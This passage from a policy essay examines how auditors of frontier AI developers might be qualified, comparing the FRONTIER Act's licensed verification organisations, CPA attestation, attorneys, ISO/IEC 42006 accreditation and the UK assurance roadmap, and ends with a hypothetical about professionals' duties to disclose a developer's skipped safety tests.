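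IVOs would have seen unredacted material and reported to the centre. The centre could have ordered extra audits after a serious incident and referred violations to the Attorney General. It could also have suspended an IVO, revoked its licence or disciplined it in other ways. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists three grounds for revocation: material failures of independence, obsolete methods and non-compliance.

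Trahan's office defended using private organisations by calling them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Private firms would do the technical work while the government kept control over who could do it. But the government could not hand over the technical questions entirely, because it would still need enough expertise to recognise an obsolete method.

The draft would also have imposed a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum expected this to affect the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois most. Licensed federal audits could therefore have displaced the Illinois audit before it began.

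### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte introduced a revised version of these provisions on 23 July 2026 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among five cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader draft. The bill would now give the power to license to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

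The bill would require fewer companies to use a licensed auditor. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, argued that not every developer should face the same rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), only "very large" developers would have to hire an IVO. These are frontier developers that took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The thresholds for a "large" developer are $50 million and $1 billion. Both large and very large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own safety frameworks, but the auditor would not need a licence. The bill would require only "demonstrated competence", in almost the same words as the Illinois law, so this audit would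 still have the gap that a licence is meant to close.

An applicant for an IVO licence would submit a plan covering its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe corrections, its subcontractors and its staff's technical qualifications. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Independence from the industry is a broader condition than having no financial interest in one client, and it may be hard to apply to an organisation whose income comes from developers' fees. The bill leaves the details to regulations. Expert panels would advise on granting and revoking licences.

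Once hired, an IVO would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. Its lead partner would sign to certify that the report was accurate and that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it was doing about any recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether that was enough. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use. The verification rules do not require an IVO's approval before a model is released, so an IVO would have less control over releases than a European notified body whose certificate is compulsory, and its influence would come mainly from what it told the government.

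The bill lists six findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified fail to reach the required level of safety, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer did not make.
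- New technology makes its methods obsolete.
- It fails to meet its other obligations under the verification rules.

The sponsors also allowed for a shortage of qualified organisations. The duty to hire an IVO would begin at least a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with capacity to take on work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and independence, and any barriers to entering the market.

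Congress has not passed the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, wanted to add language on containing AI models and was pressing for a markup in September. A markup is a committee session to amend and vote on a bill. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that efforts to pass binding safeguards stalled in Congress that month, while companies and the White House turned to voluntary measures.

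### Fathom, Anthropic and Virginia

Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored California's SB 813, did much to shape the IVO model and promotes it to policymakers across the country. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislation, so detailed rules will not last. Fathom wants the law to set one public standard, the adequate reduction of catastrophic risk, and to let licensed organisations compete to find better ways of testing whether it is met. The government would revoke the licence of any organisation whose work proved inadequate in practice.

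Competition could also lower standards if developers preferred lenient verifiers, so Fathom's model depends on the government being willing to use that power. Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act but wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Philanthropists fund Fathom, and it takes no corporate donations, so it lacks the direct commercial interest of a firm that sells audits.

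Anthropic has been more tentative about licensing. In 2024 it expected the law would eventually require outside testing, but thought it was too early to know what the standards should be. In June 2026 it published a policy framework that would compel developers of advanced AI to work with at least one qualified independent evaluator. Evaluators would read the developer's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models and publish a review. They could openly disagree with the developer's estimate of the risks and criticise its redactions to the public version.

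Anthropic's framework includes licensing as one of several ways to increase the supply of evaluators. The company suggests "exploring a licensing system to qualify evaluators" but does not endorse one. It also proposes published standards for evaluators, help for new organisations, and government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer. This funding would address a problem that a licence alone would not solve, because a licensed auditor may still depend on the client for future fees. Anthropic would itself be subject to these evaluations.

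Earlier versions of Virginia's SB 384 would have created a licensing structure for IVOs similar to the one in the Great American AI Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The version enacted in 2026 instead directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how such a framework might develop.

### What the proposals take from tax licensing

Under the federal proposals, as with the licensing of enrolled agents, a public authority would decide who may enter the profession, set rules on conflicts of interest and have the power to end the right to practise. The FRONTIER Act would also require a named person to sign each report. It goes further than enrolment by reserving the assessments it requires for licensed IVOs. None of the proposals includes a right to represent clients; an IVO would instead report on its client to the government.

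The largest difference is that the IVO licence belongs to an organisation, whereas enrolment belongs to a person. The FRONTIER Act has no examination for individual assessors, no required hours of continuing education and no personal licence for the lead partner who signs. If an IVO lost its licence over a careless assessment, the bill's licensing rules would not automatically stop that partner from joining another IVO, whereas a disbarred enrolled agent cannot practise before the IRS at any firm. But a licence held by the organisation does put pressure on the managers who set the staffing and time for each assessment.

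The grounds for losing the licence differ too. Tax sanctions generally depend on the practitioner's own fault, and practitioners do not lose the right to practise merely because the IRS rejects a client's position. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could lose its licence because a model it had verified proved inadequately safe, even if the IVO had been careful. It could also lose its licence because changes in technology had made its methods outdated, whereas the IRS does not withdraw an agent's enrolment for that reason.

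Circular 230 also sets out milder penalties and a disciplinary procedure, while the FRONTIER Act would mostly leave these details to regulations. The Act's verification rules set fines for developers but none for IVOs, which would also be immune from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Revocation would therefore be the main penalty for a bad IVO.

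## The case for relying on accountants and attorneys

The FRONTIER Act would have the government create a new class of licensed auditors. A different view is that accountants and attorneys could do the work under the licences they already hold. Both professions have entrance examinations and disciplinary authorities. CPAs must also be independent of any company they audit. Firms that sign audits generally undergo peer review every three years, in which accountants from another firm inspect a sample of their work. Large firms carry professional liability insurance, which might compensate people harmed by a careless report.

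A state that accepted these credentials would not have to write an examination or find experts to judge applicants. It would also have a strong sanction from the start, because a CPA who signed a reckless report on an AI developer could lose the right to sign any audit, including the financial audits that many CPAs depend on for their living. California already lets the accountants' own board discipline licensed accountants who audit AI.

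The argument is stronger for accountants than for attorneys, because accountants have a general procedure for checking what other people claim.

### How an attestation engagement works

In an attestation engagement, an accountant examines another party's claim and signs a report on whether the evidence supports it. The subject need not be financial. *AT Section 101*, a standard of the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, lists internal controls, corporate governance and compliance with the law among the possible subjects.

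The company first makes a claim, called an "assertion", that something meets stated criteria, either on a single date or over a period. The accountant ordinarily gets this claim in writing.

The criteria must be suitable as well as agreed. In 2025 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and its Canadian counterpart published a report on AI assurance. According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, the report calls for criteria that are relevant, objective, measurable, complete and understandable. The claim "our model is safe" would not meet this standard, because two competent accountants could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

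How much evidence the accountant gathers depends on the service. The AICPA's standards distinguish examinations, reviews and agreed-upon procedures, according to the Journal of Accountancy. In an examination, the accountant collects enough evidence to give an opinion with a high level of confidence. In a review, the accountant does less work and reports only whether they found anything that would require a material change to the claim. For agreed-upon procedures, the accountant performs specified checks and reports the findings without drawing a conclusion. Any of these could satisfy a law that required only "an independent report". The Illinois auditor has to state whether the developer substantially complied, which seems to require an examination.

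The accountant then signs an opinion. The opinion is unqualified if the claim is sound, qualified if the claim is sound apart from a stated problem, and adverse if the claim is materially wrong. An accountant who cannot get enough evidence may have to disclaim an opinion, which means declining to reach any conclusion.

### Checking a developer's safety framework

Suppose a developer claims that throughout 2028 it followed its own safety framework in all material respects. The framework requires it to test every new model, before release, for the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. If a model scores above a set level, a senior safety officer must approve the release in writing.

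The accountant would first check that the safety team's list of models released that year was complete by comparing it with other records, such as customer bills. For each model, the accountant would look for dated test results and, where the score was high enough, the officer's approval. System logs could show whether anyone had changed the results afterwards. If the developer had released one model two days before its tests finished, the accountant would have to decide whether the lapse could affect the judgement of someone relying on the report. If so, the accountant would probably issue a qualified opinion describing the lapse. If the developer refused to hand over the logs, the accountant might have to disclaim an opinion.

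The accountant never has to decide whether the tests were any good, which suits the main task of an Illinois auditor. Attestation standards could also make the Act's vague reference to "generally accepted auditing standards" somewhat more specific. The Act's detailed assessment of internal controls would still go beyond a standard opinion.

The weak point here is that the developer has written the criteria. The joint accounting report lets the company being examined choose the criteria, but whoever commissions the work decides whether they are appropriate. Under the Illinois law, the developer would do both. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit software company Caseware calls the discussion of which risks and criteria to cover "scope negotiation". An accountant can check a promise to run three named tests, even if the tests are poor, but not a promise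 to test models "thoroughly". A developer with a narrow, precise framework could therefore get a clean opinion more easily than one with an ambitious, loosely worded framework. Desai warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement of the system.

AI systems also change, so evidence gathered on a single day may soon be outdated. The joint report suggests that audits cover a period, perhaps six months or a year. Accounting Today's *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked*, an opinion column, argues that AI can be audited even though it changes quickly. It argues that bank auditors check the controls over the system that processes transactions instead of examining every transaction. An AI auditor could likewise examine how a company trains and evaluates its models instead of checking every output.

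The column argues that secrecy is the larger obstacle. It concludes that an auditor would have to disclaim an opinion because developers do not disclose their models' weights (the numerical parameters that determine the output) or full details of their training. That is too pessimistic for an audit of a safety framework. An accountant does not need the weights to find out whether a company ran a test and acted on the result, and an Illinois auditor's right of access should cover the necessary records. The objection is stronger if the auditor must predict how a model will behave in untested conditions.

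### What the accounting bodies have said

Accounting bodies have promoted AI assurance since 2025, and their members would earn fees from it. Melissa Robertson of CPA Canada, a co-author of the joint report with AICPA, called accountancy a "regulated profession grounded in trust" in a statement carried by National Law Review's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI*. The report acknowledged that suitable criteria were lacking. It called for CPAs to help develop them, according to Sibayan (2025) in *CPA Canada, AICPA Report Highlights Importance of Closing the AI Trust Gap*. Accountants would then help write the standards for a service they sell.

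The Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors of listed companies, made a similar case in its October 2025 article *Building Trust in AI*. The article describes these auditors as "trusted gatekeepers" whose independence, professional standards and experience with controls set them apart from other providers. They are not full gatekeepers for AI, because a company that wants AI assurance only to impress customers can go without it if an auditor refuses to sign. The article concentrates on how companies use AI, including their policies, controls and compliance with regulations, and mentions that KPMG and PwC have begun selling AI assurance. PwC advertised its service as a response to growing demand from businesses.

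*A new frontier*, by a staff writer at the AICPA, acknowledges that CPAs are not the only people who could audit AI. It expects the work to resemble System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports. In a SOC engagement, a CPA examines the controls of a company that provides services to other businesses, such as a payroll processor, so that its customers do not each have to inspect them. A SOC 2 engagement covers security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

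The AICPA built on this model in 2026 by partnering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) to review business risks from AI systems and agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The service combines a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, and includes technical tests repeated every quarter. Separately, the AICPA has proposed new SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). KPMG expects the revision to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

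These projects mainly concern risks to business customers, such as leaked data and unreliable agents, whereas an Illinois auditor must check how a developer manages the risk of mass casualties. The AICPA's other work is further from that task. Its October 2026 guidance covers AI in preparing and auditing financial statements (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). The AICPA is also revising its attestation standards, but Accounting Today's *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation standards* reports that both new subject-specific sections cover sustainability. Accountants can use the general standards for AI, but those standards do not explain how to judge a dangerous-capability test.

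Existing safeguards also don't guarantee careful work. CPAs have warned in the Journal of Accountancy that a push for high-volume SOC services may reduce quality and objectivity. This weakens the case for relying on accountants, because SOC reports are the proposed model and licensed CPAs already sign them. Public inspection can expose poor work in financial auditing. *AI: Building Better Independent Auditors?* (2026) reports that the share of EY's inspected audits with serious deficiencies fell from 28% in 2024 to 5% in 2025. But the PCAOB inspects audits of listed companies' accounts, which would ordinarily exclude a report on an AI safety framework. Peer review could cover such a report, but the reviewers would also be accountants and might not notice a technical mistake.

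### What attorneys could add

An Illinois auditor will have to answer legal questions as well as factual ones. For example, the auditor may need to decide whether a modified model counts as a new one or whether a company's statement about catastrophic risk was materially false. Attorneys can give legal advice on such questions, but an accountant's compliance report ordinarily includes a warning that it is not a legal determination.

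Attorneys also owe duties to courts. They may not knowingly make a false statement to a judge or offer evidence they know to be false, even if it would help the client. Many have investigated companies by interviewing employees and reviewing documents. Courts and government agencies sometimes rely on attorneys to monitor a company after a settlement.

These strengths do not make an ordinary attorney an independent verifier. The duties to courts matter mainly in legal proceedings, but an audit report goes first to the developer. Attorneys have no general equivalent of the attestation standards to tell them how much evidence they need before vouching for a client's conduct, and they often give legal opinions on facts they have assumed to be true. The profession has no routine peer review, and most states do not require malpractice insurance. Its conflict rules protect clients, whereas an auditor's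 independence rules protect the people who read the report. An attorney must also keep a client's confidences, and legal privilege could keep some findings from officials.

A statute could avoid some of these problems by making attorneys answer to the state instead of the developer, much as a court-appointed monitor answers to a court. Without such a change, attorneys would be more useful as legal advisers to an audit team than as its leaders.

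### What a CPA licence does not test

The main objection to relying on accountants is that the CPA exam does not test knowledge of AI models. It covers accounting, auditing and tax. Since 2024 candidates have also chosen one of three specialist sections, one of which covers information systems and SOC engagements. A candidate can skip that section, and even someone who passes it need not know how to tell whether a model is concealing an ability or whether a safety test was too easy.

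The education rules also exclude many people who do know the subject. In Bloomberg Government's *AI-Focused Accounting Is Hindered by State CPA Licensing Laws* (2026), Jack Castonguay, a CPA who teaches at Hofstra University, writes that New York requires candidates to take 33 semester hours of accounting, 18 of them in upper-level classes, and another 36 in business. A firm could hire a brilliant AI engineer and teach them accounting rules, but without those credits the engineer could never sign an audit opinion. Castonguay found that 31 states had cut the total requirement from 150 hours to 120, but many had kept the same accounting and business credits, which leaves students less room for computer science.

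Castonguay is concerned with the staffing of financial audits, but many states also reserve reports under the AICPA's attestation standards for licensed firms, so the same barrier would apply to AI assurance under those standards. A researcher with ten years' experience testing models could not sign the report, even though a CPA with ten years' experience in hotel accounts could hold the necessary licence. Professional standards would, however, forbid the CPA from accepting the work without a competent team.

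### Specialists under a licensed signatory

Accountants reply that they already sign reports on matters outside their training. An auditor who cannot calculate a company's pension liabilities engages an actuary. The auditor must assess the actuary's competence and objectivity, understand the field well enough to set the task, and judge whether the findings are reasonable. The auditor remains responsible for the whole opinion. A clean opinion ordinarily does not mention the actuary, because a mention might lead readers to think that the two share responsibility.

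The profession proposes the same arrangement for AI. In *A new frontier*, Richard Jackson, who leads AI assurance at EY, describes a "two-in-the-box mentality", with an auditor and an IT professional assessing the risks together. According to the joint report, some teams led by CPAs will need data scientists or AI engineers. Desai thinks both technical and assurance skills are necessary, and that neither qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Some accounting firms have also acquired separate AI credentials. Sensiba, for example, is accredited to certify companies' AI management systems under the international standard ISO 42001, and provisionally accredited as an AIUC-1 auditor. Firms would have less reason to get these credentials if clients thought a CPA licence was enough.

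This reply works best when the specialist supplies only part of the evidence. In the biological weapons example, the accountant could check the dates, the approvals and the list of models, while an engineer confirmed that the test files were genuine. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would judge whether a model was safe enough. If an accountant led that assessment, nearly the whole conclusion would depend on the specialists, and the accountant would be signing a conclusion they could not effectively challenge. The signature would still identify someone to discipline if the conclusion proved wrong, but that person could say they had reasonably trusted the experts.

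An AI specialist is also harder to check than an actuary. Actuaries have their own examinations and established methods, so an accountant can ask whether they followed those methods. People who evaluate frontier models have no comparable credential, and the science of evaluation is still unsettled, so the accountant would have to rely heavily on the specialist's reputation. If a specialist did careless work, a state accountancy board could discipline the CPA who signed the report, but it could not stop an unlicensed specialist from joining another firm's audit team.

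Specialists could also have little influence over the audit opinion. An engineer who thinks a developer's tests were inadequate can object, but the accountant decides what to conclude. In Illinois, a report could therefore name a specialist who rejects its conclusion. Legislators could require the lead specialist to sign the technical findings separately, but they would then have to decide who is qualified to sign.

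## The case for accrediting organisations, or for waiting

An AI audit usually needs several kinds of specialist, and a personal licence does not show whether a firm has assembled the right ones. Some scholars and officials therefore favour accrediting firms. Business groups have argued for waiting because they doubt that the field has the standards or the people to make a credential meaningful.

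### ISO/IEC 42006

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage the AI it develops or uses. A company that wants to prove it meets the standard hires a certification body to inspect its management system and issue a certificate. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for these bodies, including the competence of their auditors.

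A national accreditation body can then check the certification bodies. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) does this, and it began with a pilot scheme. Its first group included Schellman and TUV UK, and another 12 organisations were applying in 2025. Accreditation is voluntary, so a firm that lost it could go on selling certificates.

BSI (2025), the UK's national standards body, presented the new standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. Hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance, and BSI warned that many of these services come from AI developers, whose independence is questionable. BSI has its own commercial interest, because it sells copies of the standard and certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001.

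An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate concerns a company's management, so it does not show that any particular model is safe. It may not show much about the management either. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) quotes an auditor who thought a company could meet some of the standard's criteria "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 would be some evidence that a firm could check whether a developer followed its safety framework, as Illinois requires, but not that the firm could judge a test for biological weapons risk.

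### The UK roadmap

In the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), officials compared three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance:

- **Professionalisation:** individuals would earn a certificate or join a professional register by showing that they had the necessary skills.
- **Process certification:** a firm would obtain a quality mark for a particular method, such as the way it tests a system for bias.
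- **Accreditation:** UKAS would confirm that a firm could do assurance work competently, impartially and consistently.

The government thought professionalisation had the most potential in the near term. It found the market too immature to benefit fully from accreditation, because firms' services differ so much that general requirements would be hard to write, and there are few technical standards to base them on. It thought accredited certification of management systems was the most feasible way to improve firms for now.

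Process certification had other drawbacks. Officials pointed to a scheme for cybersecurity products, under which certification took six months to a year on average and cost too much for many firms. A certificate for an AI testing method could also imply that experts agreed on the method when they did not, and could discourage a firm from improving it.

But the government did not propose a licence for individuals. It thought that setting up a regulated industry body immediately "may be premature", so it planned to convene a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills that assurance work requires. Professional certification or registration could follow, perhaps starting with auditors, because auditing is more mature than other kinds of AI assurance. The roadmap therefore supports preparing for a personal credential more than it supports accrediting firms.

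Progress has been slow. *One year on* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, reports that the consortium was still working on the code and the skills list in September 2026. The field still had no professional body to set and uphold standards. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, chairs the consortium and had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals.

Accountants see less need to start from scratch. Esther Mallowah is head of technology policy at ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), she argued that accountants can apply ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance engagements, to AI. She left open whether the standard would be sufficient and what further guidance accountants might need.

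### Langenbucher's proposals

Langenbucher argues more directly for accreditation, based on the incentives of audit firms. Large accounting firms have a reputation to lose, but they may also sell consulting services to the companies they audit. New specialist firms have yet to earn a reputation, and some may find it profitable to attract clients by being lenient. Langenbucher doubts that strict liability would solve this, and would rather have a public authority check firms before they start auditing. Auditors would need accreditation and have to meet independence rules, as the EU's notified bodies do.

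Langenbucher would also have the client set up a committee to which its AI auditor can report problems without going through the executives responsible for them. Listed companies usually have a similar body, the audit committee, ideally made up of independent directors. The committee for AI audits would also have to make sure that engineers, lawyers and managers understand one another, because they may use a word such as "fairness" in different senses.

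Directors who are both independent and knowledgeable about AI are hard to find, so Langenbucher suggests several arrangements, including a dedicated AI committee, an internal team, and a director who links the auditor and the board. Some companies have begun to assign AI to existing committees. Citigroup gave it to its technology committee, while Lockheed Martin divided it among three committees. The board committees promised under the White House Accord could serve as the auditor's point of contact, but the accord does not give them that role.

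Under the last proposal, auditors would publish their testing methods and standards but disclose each client's result only as a certificate or a score. Competitors and officials could then spot a weak method without seeing a client's secrets. The public would learn less about each developer than under the Illinois law, which requires a redacted report. Langenbucher accepts that auditors would lose some competitive advantage and that the field might settle on standards too early.

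Accreditation does not guarantee that a firm will audit thoroughly enough. Langenbucher describes the case of PIP, a French manufacturer that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, an approved notified body, was responsible for assessing the company. The EU's highest court held that the rules then in force did not generally require notified bodies to make unannounced inspections, examine individual devices or read the manufacturer's business records. EU rules now require unannounced visits. An accreditation scheme for AI auditors would likewise need to specify what the auditors must check for themselves.

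### The business groups' case for waiting

The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and EY, opposed California's AB 1405 in a letter to the state Senate. It argued that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a robust framework for auditors' professional conduct and enough resources. It said there was no guarantee that the field would be ready by 2027, when the bill was then due to take effect. Earlier in 2025, according to the California Assembly, the group had only expressed concern, and the bill had no formal opponents.

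A coalition including the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechCA called the bill premature. According to a Senate committee analysis carried by CalMatters, the coalition warned that costly, inconsistent and potentially ineffective audits could damage trust in both AI and auditing. This concern is serious, because a bad audit can do more harm than no audit if people rely on it. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools needed a certificate before going on sale. Many people may therefore assume that a certificate covers more than the auditor checked.

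Independent evidence supports the view that the field is immature. The UK government could not easily judge the quality of existing AI assurance certificates, and found that no UKAS-accredited organisation had issued any of them. It also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

The Business Software Alliance preferred that companies run risk management programmes and carry out impact assessments, in which they identify the risks of their own systems and plan how to reduce them. It also wanted international organisations, rather than California, to set the standards. Companies already use impact assessments in fields such as privacy, so they would need less preparation. But this approach relies on a company's judgement of itself, which an outside audit is meant to avoid.

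Part of the objection applied to a different bill, AB 1018, which proposed compulsory audits of automated systems that make important decisions about people. AB 1405 dealt with the auditors. If no law requires an audit, a register of auditors costs most companies little, but it does cost the state money. The Government Operations Agency estimated the cost of the 2025 version at $5 million to $10 million a year, even though it involved only enrolment, publication and complaints. A licence with an examination would probably cost more.

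Legislators answered the objection about timing by moving the start of registration to 2029. They were less successful with standards. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office had announced a plan to pair the register with a state commission that would have written voluntary AI safety standards, but legislators later dropped the commission from SB 813. The law does not require the agency to write its own professional standards before the register opens.

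### The general case against occupational licensing

Critics of licensing in other occupations have a broader complaint, which they have also applied to tax. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) is an American think tank that favours free markets. CEI's *IRS Licensing of Tax Preparers Is Ripe for Abuse* opposed a 2021 bill that would have required paid tax preparers to hold a licence. It made three main arguments:

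- **Cost and competition:** large firms such as H&R Block could afford to get their employees licensed, but thousands of part-time preparers could not. These preparers would close, and their customers would have to pay the large firms' higher prices.
- **Government power:** the IRS could threaten the licence of a preparer who argued too strongly for clients, and would run the disciplinary hearing itself.
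- **Illegal work:** some taxpayers would turn to cheaper "ghost preparers", who do not sign the returns they prepare and so escape liability for mistakes.

CEI presents no data on how licensing affects the price or quality of tax preparation, but its reasoning about competition applies well to AI auditing. Small evaluation labs know a great deal about frontier models but may lack the staff and money for a long application. A demanding licence could therefore leave the work to large accounting firms that know less about the subject.

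Detailed audit rules can have this effect even without a licence. The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms. One practitioner whom Groves and colleagues interviewed complained that the Act's requirements were so hard to meet that most of the work had gone to the four biggest accounting firms. This is only one person's account.

Higher prices are less of a concern for frontier developers than for taxpayers. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue can afford a higher audit fee, although a small developer might struggle if the same rules later applied to it. "Ghost" auditors are also unlikely in Illinois, where the developer must publish a redacted version of a report that identifies the people who did the work. Political pressure remains a danger, because officials who could revoke an auditor's licence might use that power to protect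 a favoured company from criticism, or to punish an auditor for clearing a company they disliked.

### What practitioners told the Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, studied what a profession in the field should look like. For the study, Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and experts between November 2024 and February 2025. The interviewees included AI auditors, model evaluators, specialists in technical standards and training providers.

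Nearly all the interviewees thought that some form of certification or accreditation would help, but the study concluded that it was "not a silver bullet". Clients who cannot judge an auditor may not be able to judge the auditor's certificate either. Experienced people already have work and may not bother to apply, so a certificate could become a sign of inexperience. It could also go out of date as models and laws change. Two interviewees wanted regulators to act against certified people who broke professional rules, because a certificate that cannot be withdrawn is of little use.

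Groves and colleagues recommend a modular system with separate tracks. One person might qualify in technical testing, another in risk management and a third in law. The system could have entry and advanced levels, and specialist qualifications for fields such as healthcare or finance. Privacy professionals already combine credentials in this way. Toxicologists on a British register must recertify every five years.

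This modular design suits audit teams better than a single examination, because no one would have to master every subject. Enrolled actuaries already hold a similarly narrow credential in tax. But someone would still have to decide which tracks each audit requires. If the audited company decided, it could choose a team that lacked expertise in the areas where the company was weak.

Groves and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is partial and that the interviewees' organisations had different and sometimes conflicting interests. Many interviewees thought their own organisation was the best one to do the certifying. The interviews also took place before Illinois and California passed their laws. At the time, Groves and colleagues expected deregulation to remove legal compliance as a reason for companies to buy assurance, and looked to market demand to fill much of the gap.

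### The reply from supporters of licensing

Supporters of licensing can answer that governments have already begun to require audits, so waiting leaves the work to anyone who offers to do it. The clearest example is New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which requires an independent auditor, but Langenbucher notes that the auditor needs no licence or other credential. The Illinois audits begin in 2028, and the companies in the White House Accord are due to hire auditors sooner, as Stan reported.

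Some audit firms also want stricter rules. Desai calls for minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest, independent checks on the quality of assessors' work and, "where appropriate", accreditation. Her firm, Schellman, was in the first group of the UKAS pilot, so requiring accreditation could give it an advantage over rivals. She also warns against making assurance too expensive for smaller developers.

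The reply is strongest where a law already requires audits. Britain can build a profession slowly because it has no general AI law that makes companies hire an auditor. Illinois has set a date for audits, and if it waits for a voluntary profession to form, developers will choose their first auditors before that profession exists. This supports some official check on auditors, but not necessarily a personal licence. Illinois could accredit firms, or keep a register and remove firms from it, without first agreeing on an exam for individuals.

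Legislators could also postpone the audits until qualified auditors are available, as the FRONTIER Act would do for the largest developers. Developers would then have no reason to hire an unqualified firm to meet the deadline, but the public would go without the audits until the government licensed an auditor.

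## Whether the professional serves the client or the public

A licence, a CPA's credential and an accreditation scheme would each control who may audit an AI developer, but the auditor's job also differs from a tax adviser's. A tax adviser acts for the client within the law, while an AI auditor reports on the client to other people. This difference matters most when the professional finds something the client wants to hide.

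### One error and four professionals

Suppose a frontier developer listed on an American stock exchange plans a large programme of safety tests on a new model. Its published safety framework requires the tests. To meet the release date, managers cancel them and use the computing power to serve customers. The finance department, unaware of the change, claims a research tax credit for the cost of the tests.

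The company has now claimed a tax credit it had no right to, and its accounts understate the tax it owes. It has also released a model without the tests it promised. A professional working for the company discovers both problems, but the executives refuse to correct either because they do not want to pay the extra tax or admit that nobody tested the model.

### The tax adviser

Section 10.21 of Circular 230 (eCFR, *Duties and Restrictions Relating to Practice Before the Internal Revenue Service*, 2002) requires a tax adviser who knows about an error to tell the client promptly and explain the consequences, such as penalties. It does not require the adviser to tell the IRS.

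A tax adviser who reported a client's suspected fraud to the IRS could get into trouble. *The Tax Adviser* explains that professional confidentiality prevents a CPA from revealing the suspected fraud to outsiders without the client's consent. The tax code separately restricts what paid preparers may disclose, but Treasury regulations allow, and do not require, a preparer to report a suspected crime to the authorities.

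The accountants' standard described by The Tax Adviser (2012) told CPAs to consider whether to keep a client who would not correct an earlier return, because the refusal casts doubt on the client's integrity. An adviser who stays must not repeat the error, and so cannot sign the next year's return if the company tries to use a leftover part of the credit on it.

The Tax Adviser (2013) points out that a sudden change in how a company treats an item can draw the IRS's attention to an error in earlier years, so the client may press the adviser to keep the old treatment. If the IRS lawfully asks for records, the adviser must hand them over unless the adviser has reasonable grounds to believe they are privileged. The adviser may keep quiet about the error, but may not lie about it or obstruct an investigation.

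### The attorney

An attorney's duty of confidentiality is broader. Model Rule 1.6, which the American Bar Association wrote and most states have adopted in some form, covers all information relating to the representation. The rule, as reproduced by the law firm HWG (2022), lets an attorney reveal information to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. An attorney may also reveal a crime or fraud that would cause substantial financial injury, if the client used the attorney's services to further it.

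The model rule permits these disclosures without requiring them, but some states require disclosure and others permit less of it. Illinois requires attorneys to reveal what is necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. Missouri's version, the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Confidentiality of Information* (1985), leaves out the exceptions for financial fraud.

Neither kind of exception fits the example well. An untested model may be dangerous, but without the tests nobody can say it is reasonably certain to kill or injure someone. The tax claim began as an honest mistake, so the attorney might not be able to treat it as a fraud unless the company later defended it dishonestly.

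The law firm Stinson advises that when a client insists on hiding income from the IRS, the attorney must explain the law and the likely penalties, and if the client persists, withdraw without preparing the return.

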